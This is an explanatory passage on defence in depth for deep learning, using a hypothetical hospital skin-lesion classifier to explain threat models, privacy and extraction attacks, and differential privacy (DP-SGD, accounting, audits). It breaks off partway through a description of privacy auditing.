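# Defence in depth for deep learning: combining access control, differential privacy and obfuscation

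## Threat models, attacks and the three kinds of defence

Deep learning trains a large neural network by adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, until it performs well on a set of examples. The trained network, or model, retains traces of those examples. It is expensive to produce but easy to copy, and slightly altering an input can change its answer. An attacker may therefore try to learn whose records were used in training, copy the model, or make it fail.

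Developers have three broad kinds of defence against such attacks: access control, differential privacy and obfuscation. Security engineers commonly advise using several defences together so that some protection remains if one fails, a practice they call defence in depth. How much protection a combination adds depends on the attacker's goal and level of access to the model.

### The hospitals and their attackers

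Suppose that a group of hospitals pools photographs of skin lesions and their diagnoses to train an image classifier that tells melanoma from harmless moles. At first the hospitals keep the model on a server. Clinics elsewhere send photographs through an interface and receive a probability for each diagnosis. Later the hospitals consider shipping the model to doctors' phones, where it would work without a network connection. This example is invented, but the literature contains similar ones. *Data Privacy and Security*, a set of MIT lecture notes, analyses both a cloud service for image prediction and a hospital's risk model that anyone may download. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on models that run on phones, uses a skin-cancer app as an illustration.

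The hospitals have four assets to protect. The first is the training records, which are the patients' photographs and diagnoses. The second is the model's weights and architecture (the layout of the network), which took data and money to produce. The third is the model's function, its mapping from photograph to diagnosis. A rival can imitate this without ever seeing the weights, and a fraudster can profit from corrupting it. The fourth is the users' inputs, the photographs that clinics send in for diagnosis. Most are of new patients who are not in the training data, so a defence that covers only the training data does not protect them. The field's vocabulary can hide such differences. For example, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify leaks of both training data and weights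 under "privacy".

A threat model states what the attacker wants, can see, can do and already knows. In MIT's cloud example, the attacker wants the model itself. They can see the class probabilities that the service returns, but not the activity of the network's inner layers. They can submit any grid of pixels, natural or not, at up to 1,000 queries an hour, and can spend up to $100,000 on computation. They also know the architecture, perhaps because the provider has described it in an academic paper.

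A system is secure under a threat model only if no attacker who fits the model could defeat the system's security goal. Calling a system "secure" therefore means little until someone has written the threat model down. The details of the model also matter. For example, an attacker limited to 1,000 queries an hour can still make a million in six weeks, so a provider who wants to rule out an attack that needs a million queries has to cap the total as well as the rate.

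Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of cryptography, a defence should hold even against an attacker who knows how it works. This rules out the assumption defenders are most tempted to make, that the attacker has never heard of the defence. Researchers call an attack that exploits full knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack.

For the hospitals, one plausible attacker is an insurer who wants to know whether an applicant was ever a patient. The insurer already has a copy of the applicant's clinical photograph, can send any photograph to the classifier, and sees the probabilities it returns. Another attacker is a rival firm that wants a free copy of the classifier. A defence that stops the insurer may do nothing to stop the rival.

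### Four attacks

**Membership inference** means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. The insurer with the photograph attempts this. Membership can itself be sensitive. In an example from the MIT notes, every record in a training set comes from a patient with HIV, so learning that someone is in the set reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because training reduces the model's error on the training records specifically, so the model is often more accurate and more confident on them than on new records. In the simplest version, the attacker computes the model's error on the record and guesses "in" if the error is below a threshold. Another version, which takes more computation, uses shadow models. The attacker trains many models on similar data, observes how they respond to records inside and outside their own training sets, and trains a classifier to recognise the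 difference. Vassilev and colleagues report that, despite the difference in computation, the two approaches have similar precision when the attacker can tolerate few false alarms.

**Data reconstruction** goes further and recovers training records, in whole or in part, from a model or its outputs. For the hospitals, this would give an outsider a recognisable copy of a patient's photograph. The MIT notes cite an attack that extracted hundreds of memorised passages from GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. The known attacks on classifiers tend to require more knowledge or access. One requires every training record except the target, and another requires the model's weights. An attacker may also compute from the model what a typical melanoma looks like, which is easily mistaken for reconstruction. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, point out that such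 an image does not violate the privacy of the people in the training set, since it shows only that the model has learned its task.

**Model extraction** means building a copy of a model, or recovering its weights, from queries or partial exposure. The rival firm could send the interface a large collection of lesion photographs, keep the answers, and train its own network, called a surrogate model, on the pairs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, exact extraction is impossible, and even finding a functionally equivalent model is computationally intractable in general. The hospitals are still at risk, because the rival needs only a copy that diagnoses about as well as the original. Extraction is also often a step towards other attacks on the original model, which an attacker can prepare by studying a good surrogate.

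An **adversarial example** is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong, such as a photograph of a melanoma with pixel changes too faint to notice that the classifier labels a harmless mole. Write C for the classifier and x for the original photograph, with its n pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

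‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change. The first condition requires the model to give a different answer, and the second requires the changed image to be valid. An attacker who has the weights can use gradients, the derivatives that show which direction to change each pixel's value. Otherwise, the attacker has to search by repeated queries or develop the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it also works on the target.

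Each of these attacks targets a trained model without altering it. An attacker who can tamper with the training data or code can also carry out a poisoning attack, which requires largely different defences.

### Levels of access

How dangerous an attacker is depends on what the hospitals expose. The levels of exposure below are ordered roughly from least to most.

| Access | What the attacker obtains | How it could arise for the hospitals |
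|---|---|---|
| Label only | The predicted class for any input | The interface returns "melanoma" or "harmless" and no number |
| Scores | A probability for every class | The interface works as the hospitals first planned it |
| Final weights | The finished model, to run and inspect offline | Someone copies the model file |
| Every intermediate state | The weights after each step of training | The saved history of the training run leaks |
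| Full control of the device | The model file, the working memory and whatever inputs pass through | A phone's owner, or malware on the phone, takes the app apart |

Label-only access and access to scores are both black-box access, meaning the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access includes at least the weights, but definitions differ on what else it requires. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, whereas the MIT notes apply it to anyone who has the architecture and the weights. The MIT definition is more convenient because it separates what the attacker can see from what the attacker already knows.

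More access never makes an attacker weaker, because an attacker can always ignore the extra information. An attacker who receives scores can keep only the top label and run any label-only attack. One who holds the weights can run the model to produce the scores, without a query limit. In general, if an attack A works from a view v of the system, and a second attacker has a richer view w from which a known function f produces v, the second attacker can run A on f(w) and do exactly as well. The best possible attack from the richer view is therefore at least as good as the best from the poorer one. If two attackers have the same goal and prior knowledge, a defence that holds against the one with the weights also holds against the one with only the scores, though the converse need not be true.

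This claim is about the best possible attack. A particular published attack that uses the weights may well do worse than a clever one that uses only scores, so a tester who tries only the weight-based attack can overestimate how well the model is protected.

Full control of a device does not include the intermediate states of training, because a phone that runs the finished model does not contain its training history. In MIT's hospital example, the attacker may download the weights but cannot obtain the checkpoints that the hospital saved during training. The two levels at the bottom of the table therefore both include the final weights, but each adds something that the other lacks.

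Putting the model on a phone exposes it to considerably more attacks. Huang and colleagues separate attackers who control only the inputs, attackers who can read or modify the model file, and attackers who can observe or interfere with the computation as it runs. An attacker with full control of the phone can do all of these things. Encrypting the file does not fully protect the model, because the phone has to decrypt it to use it, and the attacker may be able to copy it from memory at that moment. With the model on phones, patients' photographs no longer travel to the hospitals' server, where a single breach could expose many of them, but malware on a doctor's phone could read the ones that pass through it.

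### Three kinds of defence

Access control determines who may reach the data, the weights or the prediction interface, and what they receive. It includes logins, query limits and trusted execution environments (TEEs). A TEE is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that the device's owner cannot read, and it could hold the weights on a phone. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around query limits.

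Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change a randomised algorithm's output. Two privacy parameters, ε and δ, set the limit, and smaller values mean stronger protection. (This δ is unrelated to the image change above.) The standard training method is DP-SGD. At each step, it clips each example's gradient (here, the weight adjustment computed from that example) to a maximum size, then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. The guarantee applies to the training records and does not cover model extraction.

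Obfuscation means altering outputs, data or model files so that they stay usable but are harder to exploit, usually without a proof that this protects them. The hospitals might add a little noise to the probabilities, or scramble the structure of the model file before shipping it. The MIT notes list several output changes that sound like reasonable defences against membership inference, and add that many such ideas do not work.

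Access control withholds something from someone, while obfuscation hands it over in an altered form. DP limits the influence of any one record on what training produces, whoever receives the result. Both DP and obfuscation can use random noise, but only DP requires a proof of the limit on each record's influence. The noise must therefore be proportional to the most that a single record could contribute. If an engineer instead picks an amount that seems about right, the result is obfuscation.

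Rounding scores resembles both access control and obfuscation. If the model computes a 0.8734 probability of melanoma and the interface reports 0.9, the hospitals have both withheld three digits and changed the number. It seems most useful to count the rounding itself as obfuscation, and the decision about which users get rounded scores as access control.

Rounding a model's scores does not provide differential privacy (DP). If training involves no randomness, adding one patient's record might move the score for some photograph from 0.949 to 0.951. Rounded to one decimal place, the score changes from 0.9 to 1.0. An attacker who can work out the score with and without the record then knows for certain whether it was in the training data, which a meaningful DP guarantee would rule out.

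### Defence in depth

*Defense in Depth*, a short history by Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the phrase to the French and German armies of the First World War, which built deep systems of trenches and strong points to prevent a breakthrough at the front line. At Hanford, the American plutonium production site of the Second World War, the people responsible for reactor safety spoke of "lines of defense". Wellock's earliest nuclear example of "defense in depth" dates from 1958, and a letter to Congress in 1965 applied the term to civilian reactors. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) begins its nuclear history with a 1957 accident study, but the words it quotes from that study are "multiple lines of defense". The two accounts are therefore compatible, because the idea was in use somewhat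 earlier than the name.

Defence in depth has a fairly exacting meaning in nuclear safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) describes five levels, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails. Good design and construction prevent abnormal operation. Control and surveillance systems catch deviations, engineered safety features deal with accidents that the designers foresaw, and further measures limit severe accidents. The last level is emergency response outside the plant. The IAEA calls the independence of the levels a key element and says that having several levels does not justify running a plant while one is missing.

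The term has a looser meaning in computing. Teitler (2016), in *DeMISTIfying Infosec*, credits the US National Security Agency with first applying the military strategy to network security. The agency's paper, *Defense in Depth*, describes it as a "best practices" strategy that balances protection against cost, performance and operational needs. NIST's glossary entry, *defense-in-depth*, defines it as integrating people, technology and operations to set up barriers across multiple layers of an organisation, but does not require the barriers to be independent. Nuclear usage also varies more than the five levels suggest. Drouin and colleagues found that the NRC's own documents had not defined the term consistently.

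The hospitals could easily meet the looser definition with a login, a query limit and rounded scores at the interface. These defences would not meet the harder requirement of independence, because someone who stole the model file would bypass all three.

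## What differential privacy guarantees and what it leaves unprotected

Differential privacy (DP) limits what an attacker can learn about any one patient, even by stealing the hospitals' model file, because the limit applies to the weights themselves. For the same reason, the limit holds however many queries the attacker makes, as *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) points out. But DP makes the hospitals' classifier less accurate, and it protects only one of their four assets, the training records.

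### The definition

Suppose that the hospitals could train their classifier on either of two datasets: D, which includes a certain patient's record, and D′, which lacks that record but is otherwise the same. If training involves random choices, each dataset could lead to many different classifiers, some more probable than others. DP requires these probabilities to be similar for the two datasets. Formally, a randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for every set S of possible results,

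Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The left-hand side is the probability that training on D produces a result in S. For example, S might contain every classifier that gives the patient's photograph a melanoma probability above 0.95. Because the inequality must hold for every S, it covers tests that no attacker has thought of yet. It must also hold with D and D′ exchanged, so it limits the effect of either adding or removing a record.

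The factor e^ε limits how much the two probabilities can differ. If ε and δ are both 0, no record has any effect, so the classifier cannot learn anything from its training data. At ε = 0.1 the probabilities can differ by about 11%, at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 8 by a factor of about 3,000. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) call the worst-case implications of ε ≈ 8 "dubious".

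δ is a small extra allowance, which researchers often describe as the probability that the ε limit fails. Demelius, Kern and Trügler (2023), in *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning*, say that developers typically set it below one divided by the number of records. To see why, imagine a procedure that trains nothing and simply publishes each record with probability δ. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With 100,000 records and δ = 1/100,000, it would publish one patient's record on average. Abadi and colleagues note that the definition likewise permits DP-SGD to reveal a few training records outright, though they suggest that this may be a weakness of the theory and not of the algorithm.

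### What the definition means for membership inference

Suppose that the insurer has a test that answers "in" whenever the classifier belongs to some set S. The test's true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability of that answer when the applicant's record was in the training data, Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability of the same answer when the record was absent, Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Putting these into the definition gives TPR ≤ e^ε·FPR + δ. The definition also applies to the answer "out", with the datasets exchanged, so 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε(1 − TPR) + δ. Solving this for TPR and keeping whichever limit is lower gives

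TPR ≤ min(e^ε·FPR + δ, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ − FPR)).

If the insurer accepts wrongly flagging 1% of the people who were never patients, random guessing would identify 1% of the real patients. The table gives the largest share of real patients that any test could identify at that false-positive rate, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
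| 4 | 55 | 55% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

Differential privacy's limit on what an insurer can learn about an applicant from a classifier is strong at ε = 1 and close to worthless at ε = 8. Leaving δ aside, seeing the classifier can multiply the odds that the applicant was a patient by at most e^ε. An insurer who starts with a 1% suspicion could end with at most 2.7% at ε = 1, but 97% at ε = 8.

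These are upper limits, and how close real attacks come to them depends on what the attacker can see and control. They hold even against an attacker who knows every other record in the training set. Modi and colleagues explain that the standard analysis of DP-SGD also assumes the attacker can see the weights after every step of training, so the guarantee still holds if those weights leak.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what the attacker is trying to learn. An employer might already know that a patient's photograph was in the training set and want to know whether the recorded diagnosis was melanoma. The relevant comparison is then between two datasets in which the same patient has different diagnoses, rather than between datasets with and without the patient. Changing a diagnosis amounts to removing one record and adding another, so a guarantee of (ε, δ) for adding or removing a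 record implies only (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) for replacing one, as *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) shows. A direct calculation for DP-SGD can improve on this, but the protection is still weaker than the original ε suggests. Most DP software reports the figure for adding or removing a record, so a developer who wants to protect diagnoses may overestimate how well the software protects them.

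### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training computes the gradient for a batch of examples and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. DP-SGD modifies this procedure so that no single example can have much effect on any step.

1. **Sampling.** The algorithm puts each record into the current batch with a fixed probability q, independently of the other records. A given patient's record therefore has no effect on most steps, and an attacker does not know which steps it did affect.
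2. **Clipping.** The algorithm computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch. If a gradient is longer than a chosen maximum R, the algorithm scales it down to length R. A gradient of length 5R shrinks to R, while one of length 0.6R stays as it is. Adding or removing one record can now change the sum of the gradients by at most R.
3. **Noise.** The algorithm adds random noise to the sum, drawing it separately for each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation σR. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
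4. **Updating.** The algorithm divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size and moves the weights.
5. **Accounting.** A program called an accountant computes ε for a chosen δ from q, σ and the number of steps.

In symbols, if θₜ stands for the weights at step t, gᵢ for the gradient of record i, η for the step size and L for the expected batch size, the update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/L) · [Σ clip(gᵢ, R) + Zₜ], where Zₜ ~ N(0, σ²R²I).

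The sum is over the records in the batch, Zₜ is the noise, and I is the identity matrix, so the noise on each weight is independent.

Abadi and colleagues compare adding DP to the training procedure to "open-heart surgery", because it changes the core of how a model learns. Some common techniques are incompatible with it. For example, batch normalisation rescales the network's internal values using averages over the whole batch, so one patient's photograph affects the gradients for other photographs. Clipping each gradient separately then no longer limits that patient's influence.

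Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise, because the algorithm adds it once per batch and then divides it by the number of examples. Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, in September 2025. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes 100,000 training steps with an average of 517,989 text sequences per batch and a noise multiplier of 0.614, which gave ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. After the division, the noise across all billion weights has a total length of about 0.04R, while the average clipped gradient can be up to R long. With the same noise multiplier and a batch of 64, the noise would be about 300R long, too large for the model to learn from the examples. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in an announcement also titled *VaultGemma*, therefore advise developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they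 would use without DP.

### Composition and post-processing

If the hospitals release several results computed from the same records, an attacker can combine them. DP limits the combined privacy loss through composition. Releasing one result with parameters (ε₁, δ₁) and another with (ε₂, δ₂) satisfies DP with parameters no worse than (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). If the hospitals retrain on the same patients every month at ε = 1 and publish each version, simple addition gives ε = 12 after a year. More refined theorems give lower totals, especially for many small releases. DP-SGD depends on these theorems because each training step is effectively a release, and VaultGemma's training had 100,000 steps.

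Post-processing does not add to the total. If M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP and f is any procedure that does not use the private data, then f(M(D)) also satisfies (ε, δ)-DP. This is because f's result falls in a set T exactly when M's classifier falls in the set S of classifiers that f turns into members of T, and the definition already limits the probability of every such S. If f is random, the same argument applies to each possible outcome of its random choices. The hospitals can therefore compress the finished classifier, publish it or run it on phones without weakening the guarantee. An attacker's computations are also post-processing, so no amount of computing power will help them get around the guarantee.

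This holds only if nobody uses the private data again. Suppose the hospitals train twenty classifiers, test them all on the patients' photographs and release the most accurate. The choice depends on the photographs, so the privacy accounting must include it. The accounting must also include any use of those photographs to adjust the released classifier's probabilities.

Composition and post-processing also explain why it is usually better to add noise during training than to each prediction. Demelius and colleagues point out that when a developer adds noise to a model's predictions, every answer increases the total ε, so the developer has to limit the number of queries. With DP-SGD, ε increases only during training, however many queries the model later answers. An alternative called PATE has a similar advantage. Each hospital would train its own "teacher" classifier. The teachers would then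 vote on the diagnoses of public, unlabelled photographs, with noise added to the vote counts, and a "student" classifier would train on the results. Only the votes count towards ε, so the hospitals could then discard the teachers and let clinics query the student without limit. They would, however, need suitable public photographs.

A DP guarantee covers only the data used in the private training. Developers often take a model that someone else trained on public text or images and fine-tune it (train it further) on private data with DP. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that this does not protect people in the original training data, whose details the model may already have memorised. Similarly, training the original model with DP does not protect data used in later fine-tuning without it. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026)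 fine-tuned VaultGemma, which was pretrained with DP, on text containing email addresses and phone numbers. They did not use DP for the fine-tuning, and could extract 46% of the addresses and numbers that appeared 50 times.

### The unit of privacy

The definition compares datasets that differ by one record, but a patient may have several. Someone whose mole doctors photographed at three appointments contributes three photographs, and a guarantee for each photograph is weaker than a guarantee for the patient. Pradhan and colleagues give the standard formula for a group of k records:

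Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) · δ.

If a patient has three photographs in the training set and each is protected with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the effective ε for that patient is 3 and δ is eleven times larger. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the insurer might detect up to 20% of such patients, compared with up to 2.7% if each had only one photograph.

The hospitals could avoid this by treating the patient as the unit of privacy, combining the gradients from all of a patient's photographs and clipping the result to length R so that the noise hides the patient's whole contribution. The model would lose more accuracy for the same ε, because a patient with ten photographs could influence training no more than a patient with one.

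VaultGemma's unit of protection is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or fragments of words). Google split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate unit. For a short document that appears in seven sequences, the group formula turns ε = 2 into ε = 14, and e^14 is about 1.2 million. Such a document has almost no formal protection, though documents from most sources were sampled fewer than three times. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user would be better where it is clear which data belongs to whom, as it is for hospital records but not for most web text.

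### Who sees the raw data

In the central model of DP, a trusted organisation called the curator collects the raw data and runs the private algorithm. DP-SGD on a hospital server works this way. According to NIST's privacy blog, this arrangement needs the least noise, but many organisations that collect data are not considered trustworthy.

The local model removes the need to trust the data collector. Each person randomises their own data before sending it, so the protection holds even if someone intercepts the data or the collector is dishonest. OpenDP's *The Local Model*, a guide from a project that develops open-source privacy software, warns that this reduces accuracy. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 people report whether they have had melanoma, and each tells the truth with probability 3/4 and lies with probability 1/4. Either answer is then three times as likely from someone for whom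 it is true as from someone for whom it is false, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. An analyst can correct for the lies on average, but the estimated total will have a standard error of about 87 people. A trusted curator with the true answers could publish the total at the same ε with a standard error of about 1.3.

Distributed designs are meant to achieve most of the central model's accuracy without a single curator. Each hospital keeps its photographs, clips its own patients' gradients and adds a share of the noise. A cryptographic protocol then reveals only the combined total. This works if enough hospitals add their share. If several leave it out, the total contains less noise than was assumed when calculating the privacy loss.

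In the central model, the raw data remains on a server, where DP does not protect it. This is one of the main warnings in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (NIST SP 800-226), the US government's guidance on DP, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025). When NIST announced the draft in 2023, it arranged the things an evaluator should check in a pyramid, with ε at the top, data collection at the bottom, and factors that can undermine the guarantee, such as weak security, in between. Each part depends on those below it. In slides that NIST published about the draft, Near gave the example of someone hacking the server and noted that DP "doesn't necessarily protect data at rest".

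A small ε therefore does not stop someone from copying the photographs from the hospitals' disks. Abadi and colleagues conclude that, although the weights of a private model are no longer sensitive, every access to the raw data still has to go through a protection mechanism. With DP, the hospitals no longer need to control access to the classifier to protect patients' privacy, but they rely more on access control over the photographs.

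### Cases outside the guarantee

DP does not prevent someone from using facts about a population to draw conclusions about an individual. Suppose the classifier learns from thousands of patients that an irregular border is a sign of melanoma. The insurer could run an applicant's photograph through the classifier and conclude that the applicant probably has cancer. This may seem like a serious invasion of privacy, but the insurer would have reached nearly the same conclusion if the applicant had never been a patient, because the pattern comes from other patients' records. DP has to permit this kind of learning for the classifier to be useful.

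DP protects a secret that appears in many records no better than it protects a general fact. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. Likewise, a model trained with DP on emails can generally supply a phone number that appears in hundreds of signatures.

Noor and colleagues planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times each, then gave the models the text that came before each secret to see whether they would complete it. Without DP, Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, reproduced 16% of the secrets that appeared five times and 95% of those that appeared twenty times. Clipping without noise reduced the 95% to 39%, but the model still reproduced every secret that appeared 50 times. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the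 four models reproduced any secret in 9,600 attempts.

This is better than the theory guarantees. With the study's δ of 10⁻⁵, the additive term in the group formula exceeds 1 at only four copies, at which point the formula guarantees nothing. Noor and colleagues caution that extraction may still be possible with stronger attacks. Removing duplicates before training would be safer than relying on the noise to hide them, although near-duplicates, such as two photographs of the same mole, are harder to find.

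**Theft of the model's function.** DP limits each record's influence on the classifier, not the classifier's usefulness, so the rival firm can train a surrogate on its answers just as it could on an ordinary classifier's. Training on those answers is post-processing, so the original guarantee also applies to the surrogate and the theft would not expose the hospitals' patients any further. The hospitals would still lose their commercial advantage.

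Training with differential privacy does not protect the photographs that clinics send to the trained model for diagnosis, because the server receives them in full. Abadi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and point to cryptographic methods that let a server compute on encrypted inputs.

Differential privacy does not guarantee protection against adversarial examples. It limits how much removing any one patient's record from the training set can affect the classifier. The classifier could still misclassify an image after a few pixels are changed.

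**Poisoned training data.** DP limits what an attacker can achieve by adding records, but only if there are few of them. Suppose a fraudster wants the classifier to label any photograph that includes a small blue sticker as harmless, and that training without the fraudster's records would produce such a classifier once in a thousand runs. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the group formula shows that one planted record can raise this probability to at most 0.27%. Five records can raise it to at most 15%, but with seven the limit is above 99%. Seven records are less than 0.01% of a dataset of 100,000 photographs. Planted records do not weaken the privacy guarantee for the real patients, because it holds for any pair of datasets that differ by one record, even if the attacker chose all the other records.

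### The cost in accuracy

Clipping distorts the gradients and noise obscures them, so private models are usually less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard test in which a model sorts small photographs into ten classes, Modi and colleagues cite a best accuracy of 60% at ε ≈ 1 and more than 80% at ε ≈ 8. Models trained without DP exceed 99%. The private results date from 2021 and 2022, so newer methods may do better. But the more accurate private models had an ε at which the guarantee means very little, which illustrates a serious problem for the hospitals.

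More recently, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues tested VaultGemma, a language model trained with DP at a stricter ε of 2. They compared it with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size trained without DP, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of their tests.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
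| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. This seems fair on average, though VaultGemma is nearly nine points behind GPT-2 on HellaSwag. VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on general knowledge, as one would expect if DP suppresses facts that appear in few documents.

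Google does not appear to have released a successor to VaultGemma by October 2026. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma to show that differential privacy works at production scale.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested factual accuracy by having models write encyclopaedia articles and measuring the share of claims that the corresponding Wikipedia article supported. On scientific topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5% and Gemma 3 1B scored 50.4%. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though its training data predates the articles. The automated scoring agreed only moderately with human judges, but in a separate experiment on fine-tuned models, the judges also found more unsupported claims with DP than without.

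That experiment used GPT-J, an older open model with six billion weights, and Wikipedia articles written after its original training. Fine-tuning without DP raised the share of supported claims about AI topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. With DP, the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, which was slightly lower than before fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues also taught GPT-2 invented facts to see how much repetition each one needed. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them. The training set contained only thirty facts, and DP-SGD needs large datasets to work well, so these thresholds probably overstate the difficulty for a larger project. Even so, the results suggest that a model trained with DP on a hospital's notes would learn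 little about rare conditions.

Noor and colleagues found that the accuracy lost to private fine-tuning varied widely between models. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, DP at ε = 5 reduced Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 87% to 74% and Llama 3.2 1B's from 79% to 47%. VaultGemma's accuracy fell from 54% to 32%, which is no better than guessing among the three possible answers. However, the researchers used the same settings with and without DP, including a batch size of only 64, so a developer who chose larger batches to suit DP would probably lose less accuracy.

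Average accuracy can also hide a larger loss of accuracy for some groups. Near warns in slides for NIST that noise affects small groups more, and that DP can create or amplify systemic bias. If few of the hospitals' photographs show melanoma on dark skin, clipping and noise may remove much of what the classifier could have learned from them, and patients with dark skin would get the least reliable diagnoses.

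## How much a differentially private model leaks to different attackers

Strong guarantees reduce accuracy so much that the hospitals may be tempted to train their classifier at ε = 8, where the formal guarantee is weak, and hope that real attackers will learn far less than the guarantee allows. Researchers have tested how much attackers can learn by attacking models they trained themselves. An attacker who sees every step of training can learn about as much as the guarantee allows, at least about a specially designed record. An attacker who sees only the finished model often learns less, but how much less depends on details such as the model's initial weights.

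### Why attacks can fall short of the proof

Part of the difference comes from summarising the guarantee as a single ε and δ. The limit of 99.97% at ε = 8 in the previous section has to cover every algorithm with those parameters, including some that leak much more than DP-SGD. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, use a more exact description of DP-SGD, which applies when every training step uses every record. Detecting a record is then no easier than telling whether a number came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or from one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. At a false-positive rate of α, the highest possible true-positive rate is

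Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. For ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, μ is about 1.67. An insurer who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% could therefore identify at most 25% of the real patients. This is far below 99.97%, but still 25 times better than guessing.

The proof also assumes that the attacker sees the model after every training step. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) explain that researchers assume this partly because they have few ways to prove a stronger privacy guarantee against an attacker who sees less. Most real attackers see only the finished weights or the model's answers. It seems reasonable to expect the noise from later steps to hide what an early step revealed. Theorists have proved this for convex problems, in which the error has no separate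 valleys for training to fall into, but training a neural network is not a convex problem.

A simplified calculation shows why hiding the intermediate models might not help. Suppose that one patient's record pushes a certain weight by the maximum amount R at each of T steps, and that each step adds noise with standard deviation σR. An attacker who sees every step can average T noisy measurements of the push, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of √T/σ. An attacker who sees only the total change from start to finish measures a push of TR with noise of √T·σR, which gives the same ratio.

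The result changes if the record contributes to only k of the T steps. An attacker who sees every step, and knows which ones used the record, can ignore the rest and get a ratio of √k/σ. The attacker who sees only the total still has the noise from all T steps, so the ratio falls to k/(√T·σ). If the record contributes to one step in a hundred, the second ratio is a tenth of the first. The calculation leaves out the effect of each step on later gradients, which in a real network could preserve or erase the record's early influence.

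Finally, the proof covers any gradient that a record could produce, up to the clipping limit. A real patient's photograph may produce a large gradient early in training and a much smaller one once the model has learned to classify it. The insurer cannot choose a more revealing photograph for the applicant.

### How a privacy audit works

A privacy audit is an attack that a tester runs to measure a lower limit on how much a private algorithm leaks. A typical audit has six steps.

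1. **Choosing a canary.** The tester designs a record that should be easy to detect if the model trains on it, such as a blank image or a photograph with the wrong label.
2. **Training.** The tester trains many models with the canary and as many without it, using the same settings each time.
3. **Scoring.** The tester computes each finished model's error on the canary. A model that has memorised the canary will have a lower error.
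4. **Guessing.** The tester picks a threshold, guesses that every model with an error below it trained on the canary, and counts the false positives and false negatives.
5. **Allowing for chance.** The tester replaces the two observed error rates with upper confidence limits, FPR⁺ and FNR⁺, because a small number of models could make the attack look better than it is.
6. **Converting to ε.** The tester computes the smallest ε that is consistent with those error rates:

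ε_emp = ln[(1 − FNR⁺ − δ) / FPR⁺].

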